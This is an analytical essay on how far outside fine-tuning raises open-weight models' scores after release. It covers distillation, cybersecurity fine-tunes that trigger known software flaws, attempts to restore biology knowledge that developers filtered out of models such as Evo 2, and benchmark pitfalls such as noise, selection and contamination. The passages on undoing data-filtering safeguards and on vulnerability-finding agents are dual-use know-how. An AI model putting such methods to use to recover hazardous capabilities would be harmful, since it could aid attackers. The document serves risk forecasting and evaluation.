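Longer thinking doesn't solve the problem either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including DeepSeek's distilled ones, which it made think longer by adding "Wait" up to 12 times. It found that longer thinking was not yet effective for tasks that depend heavily on knowledge.

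Estimates of dangerous capabilities therefore depend on whether the test requires recall or reasoning. The same distillation could raise a model's score on a protocol-planning task but barely change its score on a quiz about pathogens.

### A teacher that did not exist yet

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, four months before R1 came out. DeepSeek-V3, whose base model was the starting point for R1, came out in December. Alibaba therefore could not have distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 before release, no matter how thorough it was.

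Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 conventional step-by-step solutions from the public NuminaMath set, and its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. A tester who had tried this kind of ordinary fine-tuning in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that the model could not be improved further.

The table compares three estimates that someone could have made for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024. Nobody published any of them as a forecast, so the errors are reconstructions.

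| Estimate | Value (%) | Error against DeepSeek's student, January 2025 | Error against Skywork's model, by May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further gain | 26.7 | +45.9 | +53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0 | +25.6 | +32.7 |
| Open models will catch up with OpenAI's o1 | 74.4 | −1.8 | +5.3 |

The middle row is generous, because DeepSeek had not yet published the method. The last row uses the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was already public because OpenAI had announced o1 earlier in the month Qwen2.5 came out. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden, so o1 could not serve as a teacher in the same way. But its score showed what a language model could do with long reasoning, and a forecaster could have guessed that another company would soon publish the reasoning of a similar model. That guess would have been very accurate here, but we know that only in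 hindsight, and a rule picked because it fits one case needs testing on others.

Mathematics may also be unusually hard to forecast. Zhang and colleagues found that it was the field where the best scores for a given amount of training compute kept rising.

### Teaching or eliciting?

Whether a forecaster could have predicted the gain depends partly on whether the student models already had the ability to reason. Muennighoff and colleagues think they did, because pre-training data contains a great deal of reasoning. Ye and colleagues add the condition that the model must already contain thorough knowledge of the subject.

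Ye and colleagues' best evidence is an experiment with an older model, Qwen1.5-32B, which has the same size and design as Qwen2.5-32B but saw less high-quality mathematics in pre-training. Trained on the same 817 examples, it reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for Qwen2.5-32B. If the examples had taught the mathematics, the older model should have learned much more of it. s1 also learned from data that included wrong solutions, which is easier to explain if it was copying a way of working rather than the content.

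Results for small models are harder to reconcile with this view. *OpenThoughts* needed hundreds of thousands of examples to get large gains from a model with 7 billion parameters. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters or fewer on LIMO's data and got less than 10% on AIME 2024. Perhaps small models have less latent ability for training to bring out, so they have to be taught the rest.

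If a model solves a problem in a few of 64 attempts before training and in most of them afterwards, training made an existing ability reliable. A high pass@k before training is evidence of this. Majority voting is a stricter test because the right answer has to be the most common one. DeepSeek's smallest student scored 28.9% in one attempt and 52.7% by majority vote over 64. DeepScaleR started from that student and scored 43.1% in one attempt, which is below the student's majority-vote score. Skywork's model scored 79.7%, below its starting student's 83.3% by majority vote, so both gains look like elicitation.

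The first distillation, s1, looks different because Muennighoff and colleagues could not match it by taking votes over as many as 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This doesn't prove that s1 learned something new. The released model may already produce the right answer, but too rarely to win the vote, such as twice in 64 attempts. Still, voting over its answers would not have revealed how well the model could perform after distillation.

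### Measuring what training puts into a model

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can give the same score before training. Their measure looks at how quickly the model improves during training:

EDL = Σ ℓ(i) − n × L

Here ℓ(i) is the model's loss on training example i just before it learns from that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of ℓ(i) − L over all n examples. It estimates, in bits, how much reusable information the training put into the weights.

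In a hypothetical case, two models start with a loss of 2 bits per example and end at 0.5 after training on 1,000 examples. The first model's loss falls steadily to 0.5 over the first 20 examples and stays there, for an EDL of about 15 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000, for an EDL of about 750 bits. Both improved by the same amount, but the second absorbed 50 times as much information. Rapid improvement with little absorbed information suggests elicitation.

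Donoway and colleagues also use toy models to explain why early training results can mislead. A model may pick up the answer format at once, which produces a quick gain unrelated to the subject. Or a task may require many separate pieces of knowledge. If there are 100 pieces and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 520 examples on average to see them all, and it cannot handle the whole task until then. The paper is theoretical and leaves measurements on real models to a companion study.

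The two views lead to different forecasts. If the ability is latent, a developer can measure most of the later gain before release by training on a few hundred good examples, and should assume that people with very little money can achieve it too. If the ability has to be taught, a small trial will underestimate the gain, and the forecast should depend on how much data and which teacher models outsiders are likely to get. Qwen2.5 fits the first view fairly well at 32 billion parameters and the second at 7 billion. A developer who doesn't know which view applies could train on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and see whether the score is still rising, as Guha and colleagues did up to about 30,000.

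### Distillation in 2026

Much of the 2025 jump came from adding long reasoning to models that lacked it, which can be done only once per model. Developers have since built it into their releases. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how LG trained EXAONE-4.0 to either answer directly or reason at length. OpenAI's gpt-oss came with adjustable reasoning effort. Outsiders who fine-tune such a model on mathematics start from a much higher score than they did with Qwen2.5.

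Distillation has moved on to longer tasks, such as the software work on which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B improved from 7% to 62%. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that distillation helps Chinese developers keep up on benchmarks but is "not a panacea", and that closed models remain more robust than open models with similar scores. It predicts that closed companies will gain an advantage from reinforcement learning on their users' real work, which copied solutions may not reproduce.

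Interconnects also doubts that restrictions on distillation would decide the balance between open and closed models. For post-release gains, the software results support this view, because by early 2026 several of the best came from using open-weight models as teachers, and no provider can withdraw those.

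## How far have later fine-tunes raised scores on cyber and biology tests?

In both security testing and software repair, a model reads unfamiliar code, runs commands and tries again after a failure, and a program can check the result. Training on a stronger model's successful attempts, which raised SWE-bench scores, therefore carries over to cybersecurity with little change. Biology tests often depend on knowledge, which distillation had barely improved. Underestimating a model matters more in these two fields than in mathematics, because the developer may publish something dangerous and cannot take it back.

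### CyberFactory

In August 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, described a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 that they call OpenAegis. They tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might be able to exploit. The agent receives a program's source code and a written description of one known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. A checker then runs the input on two versions of the program:

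success = crash before the repair AND no crash after the repair

The second condition rules out inputs that crash the program for some unrelated reason.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | CyberGym, one attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 397 | 17 | 29.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 | 40 | 43.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 1,000 | 32 | 51.7 |
| OpenAegis | 397 | 17 | 58.1 |

All four models used the same scaffold and tools and had up to one hour per task. Fine-tuning raised Qwen 3.5's score by 28.5 points (1.19 in log-odds), putting it above two larger open-weight models. The comparison doesn't include a forecast by Alibaba, so the 28.5 points are the error in an estimate that assumed fine-tuning would add nothing.

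Yang and colleagues made OpenAegis by fine-tuning Qwen 3.5 on the output of a teacher model, GLM 5.2. They turned public vulnerability records into practice tasks and gave GLM 5.2 a written guide to investigating a program, with no hints about any particular flaw. They kept only the attempts whose final output passed a check, then trained Qwen 3.5 on them using 256 chips. OpenAegis beat GLM 5.2 by 14.8 points, even though it did not have the guide during the test. One likely reason is that it was trained only on GLM 5.2's successful attempts.

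The records of the attempts suggest that much of the gain came from a better way of working. The guide recommends systematic exploration and checking, which Qwen 3.5 used an average of 0.01 and 0.00 times per attempt, and OpenAegis 1.32 and 1.05 times. If method matters more than new knowledge, putting the guide in Qwen 3.5's prompt might have shown part of the gain before training. Yang and colleagues tried that only with GLM 5.2, which scored 46.5% with the guide and 15 minutes per attempt, and 43.3% without the guide and an hour per attempt.

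The shared scaffold may also have suited OpenAegis better than the other models. The scaffold summarises the history of an attempt when the model's context window is 90% full, and OpenAegis's training attempts used the same procedure. When OpenAegis kept its full history, it scored 52.1%, barely above Kimi K2.7 but 22.5 points above Qwen 3.5's reported score. Summarising at 80% gave 54.5% and at 95% gave 56.8%, so the headline figure, from summarising at 90%, is the best of three settings tried on the test itself.

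A more serious doubt is that some of the 28.5 points could come from bugs, or at least projects, that the model had already seen in training. Many of the practice tasks came from ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, two public sources of known bugs in open-source software, and CyberGym also consists of known bugs. Yang and colleagues do not describe any check for overlap between the practice tasks and CyberGym.

Even a fully reliable CyberGym score would be weak evidence of how well OpenAegis could attack a real system. An attacker looking for a new flaw has no description of it and often no source code. Making a program crash is only an early step, and turning a crash into control of a computer is a separate problem with its own benchmarks. CyberGym also has no defenders to notice the attempt, and the flaws it uses already have fixes. The skill it measures is useful both to attackers and to people fixing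 software.

### Earlier security fine-tunes

A year earlier, the main obstacle was a shortage of practice tasks, because organisers of capture-the-flag contests often shut down the challenges after the event. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) got around this by simulating the challenges from 6,188 solutions that contestants had published. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant. Another simulated the computer's responses to each command, and could see the solution and give small hints. This produced 9,464 training examples without running any commands on a real machine. They left out every contest that appeared in their tests.

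*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trained Qwen3 models on successful attempts at executable capture-the-flag challenges.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Cisco built for security analysts, rather than an agent. The team, which is separate from CyberFactory's, started from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that Cisco had trained on 8 billion tokens of security text. They then trained it further on about two million worked examples and with reinforcement learning.

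| Fine-tune | Test | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAegis | CyberGym | 29.6 | 58.1 | 28.5 | 1.19 |
| Cyber-Zero-32B, from Qwen3-32B | InterCode-CTF (school level) | 65.9 | 82.4 | 16.5 | 0.88 |
| | NYU CTF Bench (university level) | 4.7 | 13.5 | 8.8 | 1.15 |
| | Cybench (professional level) | 5.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 1.39 |
| Cisco's reasoning model | CTIBench, multiple-choice questions | 65.0 | 69.1 | 4.1 | 0.19 |

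Cyber-Zero's gains on the two harder contests are about as large as OpenAegis's gain in log-odds, though much smaller in percentage points. They are also less certain. For example, the rise on Cybench from 5.0% to 17.5% is an increase from two solved tasks to seven, out of 40.

Zhuo and colleagues summarise their result as a rise from 22.0% to 33.4% over all 323 tasks. That is a log-odds gain of 0.58, smaller than the gain on any of the three tests separately. Pooling easy and hard tasks puts the overall score nearer the middle of the scale, where the same rise in percentage points is a smaller rise in log-odds. It is therefore better to calculate log-odds gains separately for each test when collecting them from different papers.

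In the same experiment, the size of the gain depended heavily on the starting model. Zhuo and colleagues also trained SWE-agent-LM-32B, the software fine-tune that reached 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and its score on the security tasks rose from 12.7% to 26.3%. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 23.2% to 27.9%. The software model gained almost three times as many points but still finished 1.6 points lower. Much of its gain probably came from recovering ability that it had lost, or had stopped showing, after its earlier specialised training.

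Cisco's 4.1-point gain fits the pattern of small gains on questions of fact, but it understates what fine-tuning added to Llama because the 65.0% baseline is the score of an earlier Cisco fine-tune of Llama. The Cisco team checked for one kind of leakage by comparing its model's scores on two similar tests of classifying vulnerabilities. The model scored 75.3% on an established test and 70.4% on one built from recent entries, so most of the ability carried over to new cases.

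### Removing knowledge before release

Research groups have good reason not to publish a model trained to excel at hazardous biology. Several have instead studied the narrower question of how much ability later training can restore if a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data. Their work provides both a stated expectation and a later measurement to compare it with, although the expectation is in words rather than a score.

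In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) expected that an attacker would find it much harder to draw out knowledge a model had never learned than knowledge it had been trained to hide. To test this, they pre-trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models, including one on all the data. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

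O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and their general knowledge had not suffered.

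The team then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The result matched the team's expectation, though the team ran the test itself.

O'Brien and colleagues caution that their models were small and weaker than others of the same size, and that their attack gives only a lower bound on what a better one could recover. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run it could easily run it for longer. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

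Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it can look up. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. A developer who tests a filtered model without a search tool would therefore underestimate what it can do with one, though a person with the same tool could also find the passage.

They also expected that training a model on false information about the subject would protect it further, but this often raised its test scores. They suspect that the false documents taught the model to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a fine-tune can score higher on a test of hazardous knowledge without learning anything hazardous, which would make a post-release gain look more alarming than it is.

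Reducing the amount of biology data seems to achieve much less than removing a whole topic. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was pre-trained on twice as much biology data.

### Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA rather than language. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its developers trained it on 9 trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, to ensure that the public model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the model did poorly on human viruses at release, so the omission appeared to have worked.

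Two outside teams later fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the missing kind of data. One of their measures was perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average loss per letter. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses blindly has a perplexity of 4.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 on 110 viral genomes and tested it on 12 others (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*). As a control, they trained a second copy on viruses that infect bacteria. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a much larger collection and also tested whether the model could rank mutations by their measured effects (*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*).

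| Measure | Evo 2 as released | After fine-tuning | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on 12 unseen viruses | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.73 (control) |
| Rank correlation with measured effects of mutations | 0.034 | 0.164 | similar to ESM 2, a protein model trained without such filtering |
| Picking out a certain kind of mutation in an unseen virus (0.5 is chance) | about 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 (specialised tool) |

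The released model performed close to chance on the excluded viruses, and fine-tuning improved it on every measure, but only slightly. The difference in perplexity between the fine-tuned model and the control was not statistically significant. Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest even after training, and consider the model's abilities too limited to exploit readily. The specialised tool in the last row did far better than the fine-tuned Evo 2, so the extra training gave users no new capability on that task.

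The model regained more ability when the new data more closely resembled the target. When Wei and colleagues held out one species and trained on its close relatives for less than one chip-hour, the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted ordinary DNA from its original training. When they held out a whole genus, the next larger group, 1,000 training steps reduced perplexity by about 20% in one family of viruses, but 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

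Wei and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activity, without changing the model's weights, and got a correlation of 0.159 on a similar mutation test, almost as high as fine-tuning had achieved. They read this as evidence that the knowledge was already in the model. However, the same method gave about 0.10 with a Llama model that had never been trained on DNA sequences, so a good part of the 0.159 may come from the fitted formula.

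The developers therefore underestimated what outsiders could restore, but neither team came close to showing that Evo 2 can design a dangerous virus. Black and colleagues tested only its predictions, not the sequences it generates. We also cannot calculate a forecast error, because the developers never estimated how far the scores might recover.

### Do higher scores help people in a laboratory?

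Biology tests measure a model's answers, but the worry is what a person could do with them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had internet access, and the other also had the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

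Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The trial is one of the few cases in this field where people recorded numerical estimates in advance. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) estimated the completion rates, and the researchers made their own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

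| | Internet only (%) | With language models (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8 | 40.4 | +21.6 |
| Experts and superforecasters | 12.0 | 27.0 | +15.0 |
| Result | 6.6 | 5.2 | −1.4 |

Experts overestimated the success rate of the group with language models by 21.8 points. Their forecast was about people using closed models, so the error doesn't belong in the same distribution as the fine-tuning gains, but it shows that expert forecasts about AI and biology can be far too high.

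The trial is weaker evidence against the experts' view of how much the models help. They expected the models to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only a 73% chance of finding a statistically significant effect even if the models tripled the odds of success. It also found signs of a modest benefit. The group with models got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

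The benefit is much clearer for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in a laboratory can't tell when an answer is wrong and don't know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

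This makes it risky to infer extra danger from a fine-tune's extra points on a biology test. But the trial compared novices who had a model with novices who didn't, so it didn't test whether a stronger model helps more than a weaker one. The novices also had four hours of instruction in using language models, and the models have since improved a great deal. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In cybersecurity, test scores are closer to a measure of practical use, because an agent such as OpenAegis produces the working input itself and doesn't need a skilled person to carry out its advice.

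## How much of a reported gain survives a fair comparison?

Each reported gain is the difference between two scores. It is overstated if poor testing lowered the original model's score, or if luck or test questions in the training data raised the later one. Researchers measured all of these errors on open-weight models in 2025 and 2026, mostly in mathematics.

### Starting scores that are too low

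Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with less informative ones. In one version, a coin toss decided whether each answer earned a reward. Another rewarded only answers that matched a known wrong answer. In both cases, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% by more than 20 percentage points.

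Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and compared the scores they reported for models before training with those in Alibaba's releases and in standardised re-tests. Most of the papers substantially understated the starting score. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the original model does when tested properly. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports 64.3% on MATH-500, almost 15 points higher than Shao and colleagues' figure.

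| What changed | Later score (%) | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Reward for the model's own most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Reward for matching a wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random reward | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Reward for putting the answer in a box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Meaningless prompt, no training | 68.8 | 19.4 | 4.5 |

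The last row comes from *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which put placeholder text, the kind designers use to fill an empty page, before each question. This raised the score almost as much as training with random rewards did.

About half of the gain from correct rewards remains when measured against the higher starting score, and less than a third of the gain from random rewards does. The correction in the last column may be too large, because the trained models might also have scored higher under the better test conditions. The only way to find out is to test the models from before and after training under the same good conditions.

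*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions were put in a chat format the models had not learned to use. Reinforcement learning taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B to handle the format, and much of its apparent gain only brought it back to the score it had before training when tested without the format.

The choice of starting model matters as much as the test conditions. Oat-Zero, an outside fine-tune of the same base model, scored 79.4% on MATH-500 in the standardised re-test. That is 15 points above the base model but 3.5 points below Alibaba's own post-trained version, which scored 82.9%, so on this test the outside fine-tune did not improve on what was already available. Oat-Zero beat Alibaba's version on AIME 2024, 28.0% to 15.7%, but scored lower on AIME 2025, 8.8% to 10.7%.

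A low starting score can still produce a real forecast error. If a developer had taken 49.4% as the most anyone could get from the model, the estimate would have been 29 points too low. But the developer could have removed much of that error by testing the model better before release, without predicting anything. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tuning the baseline with at least as much care and computing power as the new method, and stating the tuning budget.

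### Noise

If a model has the same chance p of solving each of n questions, the standard error of its score on a single run is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of its score is 9.1 percentage points on a test of 30 questions, such as AIME, and 2.2 points on a test of 500.

Real tests are about as noisy as the formula suggests. *A Sober Look* ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices of words. The standard deviation across runs was 5 to 15 points, and it was largest on the smallest tests. Changing the temperature, which controls how random those choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. The paper recommends averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

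DeepScaleR, the fine-tune of DeepSeek's smallest student, kept a little under 60% of its reported gain in such a re-test. The reported gain on AIME 2024 was 14.2 points, but the average over ten runs under standard conditions was 8.3. The re-tested gain was nearly as large on the newer questions of AIME 2025, at 8.0 points.

Gains from distillation held up much better. OpenThinker-7B beat Alibaba's post-trained Qwen2.5-7B by 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025. Its successor, OpenThinker2-7B, was ahead by 40.7 and 33.7 points. However, OpenThinker2 scored 4 to 9 points lower than the first OpenThinker on three mathematics tests missing from its announcement, so its average improvement was smaller than the AIME results suggest.

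There is also direct evidence that the gains from reinforcement learning are not all noise. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared independent training runs and found that they tended to improve on the same problems, and that which problems these were depended on the base model. If the gains were only luck, each run would have improved on different problems.

### The luckiest of a thousand fine-tunes

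Noise distorts results more when people look only at the best one. Suppose 1,000 people each fine-tune a model that solves 50% of problems, none of them improves it, and each tests their version once on 30 questions. The standard error is 9.1 points, and the highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, or about 30 points. The best fine-tune would typically solve 23 or 24 of the 30 questions, so its maker could report a score of nearly 80%.

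| How the fine-tunes are tested | Standard error (points) | Average excess of the winner (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run on 30 questions | 9.1 | 30 |
| Average of 16 runs on the same 30 questions | 2.3 | 7 |
| One run on 500 questions | 2.2 | 7 |
| Winner of the first row, tested again on 30 new questions | 9.1 | 0 |

The second row assumes that every question is a coin toss on every run. If a model instead always solves certain questions and always fails the others, all 16 runs give the same score, and repetition doesn't reduce the luck of which questions are on the test. New questions remove the winner's advantage in both cases because nobody used them to pick the winner, but 30 questions are too few for a precise score.

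A thousand real fine-tunes of one model would not be independent, because they tend to fail on the same questions. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the winner's excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured a correlation of 0.46 between the combined scores of closely related Qwen2.5 fine-tunes, which would reduce the 30 points to 22. Pooling all the questions gave a correlation of 0.90, which would reduce the excess to 9. Yang and Chen consider 0.46 the right figure for a leaderboard that averages several tests, because the smallest test contributes most of the noise. But that correlation rose to 0.92 when they allowed for chance in which subjects a test covers, so the right correction is quite uncertain.

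Developers can select in the same way before release. Yang and Chen cite evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and released the best. In simulations of the Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale. This selection inflates the release score, so any later gain looks too small.

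On larger tests the effect of luck is modest. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for 14 benchmarks by ranking the models again and again on random samples of the tasks:

inflation = √(m / N) × average of (winner's score on the sample − its score on all N tasks)

Here m is the size of each sample, and the square root scales the result to the full test. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, used 5,000 samples of 268 tasks each, with repeats allowed. The two leaders had tied at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. Across all 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To halve the inflation, a test needs about four times as many tasks.

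Luck of this size can't explain Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's 55-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. But seven of the 13 records set on that leaderboard in 2025 beat the previous record by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues can correct only for entries on the leaderboard, not for failed versions that nobody submitted.

### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

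The same model completed six of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and none in AIME 2025, so the gains from distillation on AIME 2025 are more trustworthy than those on AIME 2024. Contamination inflates a gain when training makes the model better at recalling what it has already seen, or when the fine-tuning data itself contains test questions. It doesn't necessarily inflate the gain if the model has already memorized the answers at release, because its starting score will be high too.

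Wu and colleagues think random rewards succeed by improving recall. They generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at each length. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 the gains from all the substitutes for correct rewards were between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Random rewards also failed to help Llama and OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

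Shao and colleagues have a different explanation. Their training method limits how far one update can change the probability of a word, typically to 20% of its current value. A word at 50% can rise only to 60%, but the limit for a word at 85% is 102%, which it can never reach. Training may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote out its reasoning as Python code, without running it, in 65% of its answers. Of these answers, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers.

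This habit probably explains only part of the gain. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, a rise to 90% would have lifted the overall score to about 58%, which accounts for 8 of the 21.4 points.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. When they switched the limit off, the model often still improved. They also trained DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before the training became unstable. They conclude that strong models can benefit from random rewards without contamination. The Llama result only weakly supports this, because they report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both its base model and its teacher. Its best score was also 12.5 points below the 89.1% that DeepSeek reported at release, possibly because Chen and colleagues capped its answers at 8,192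 tokens, which would cut off long reasoning.

Random rewards don't work consistently even on Qwen. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that the same method raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another, while two methods that don't limit the size of each update left it unchanged. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause of the gains as an open question, but warns that tests published before the model can make any reward look useful.

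The cause of these gains matters less to the record of post-release gains than it might seem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random-reward training to measure a model's dormant ability. On that view, a gain from random rewards is evidence that the release score was too low, since the rewards contained no information about mathematics. Shao and colleagues now write that these gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

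There is also evidence against widespread contamination of newer tests. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in AIME 2025 by predicting each model's score from its score on MATH-500:

log-odds(AIME 2025) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after 6 February 2025, otherwise 0)

Models released after that date could have been trained on the AIME 2025 questions. If that helped them, γ should be positive. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). If there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time.

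Zhang and colleagues find no clear sign of inflation, though they can't rule out a modest amount. Their regression covers leading models, many of them closed, rather than outside fine-tunes. It could also miss a leak if the newer models' MATH-500 scores were also inflated, because it would then predict higher AIME scores for them.

### Gains that are missing from the record

Other biases make published results understate how much models improve. A company that fine-tunes an open model for its own use has little reason to publish the result, and a criminal group has even less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best achievable scores may be higher than their estimates if a successful method is rare among the models they collected.

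Scores on some tests, including MMLU, are also now too close to the maximum to rise much. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters now score about 94% on the hardest level of MATH. A small gain on such a test is very weak evidence that a model has stopped improving.

Evidence is probably scarcest for dangerous skills. Hundreds of people try to raise scores in mathematics and programming, and they publish what works. Hardly anyone does this for hazardous biology, so even if the published gains there are small, larger ones may still be possible.

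The two kinds of bias don't cancel out. Re-testing can show how much of a published gain was luck, but it can't reveal fine-tunes that nobody published. The corrected gains are therefore a better measure of what outsiders have demonstrably achieved, but still only a minimum for what they could achieve.

### Rules for admitting a case

A gain should enter the record only if it meets the first three conditions below. The other conditions are too strict to require in every case, because few published gains would meet them all. For example, the problems in SWE-bench Verified are older than all the Qwen models that outsiders trained on software tasks. Gains that fail any of these other conditions can stay in the record with a label, so that readers can check whether the results change when those gains are left out.

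- **Same test.** Both scores come from the same questions, marking program, tools and number of attempts, with a prompt format and length limit that suit each model.
- **Best starting score.** The starting score is the highest reproducible result for the best version the developer had published at release.
- **Larger than the noise.** The gain is at least twice its standard error. On tests with fewer than about 100 questions, both scores are averages of ten or more runs.
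- **New questions.** A similar gain appears on questions written after the starting model's release and kept out of the fine-tuning data.
- **Outside check.** Someone other than the makers has repeated the result, or the makers have published the weights and the individual answers.
- **Known selection.** The entry gives the number of fine-tunes compared and whether the score is the maximum, a high percentile or the median.

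## Did OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss hold up?

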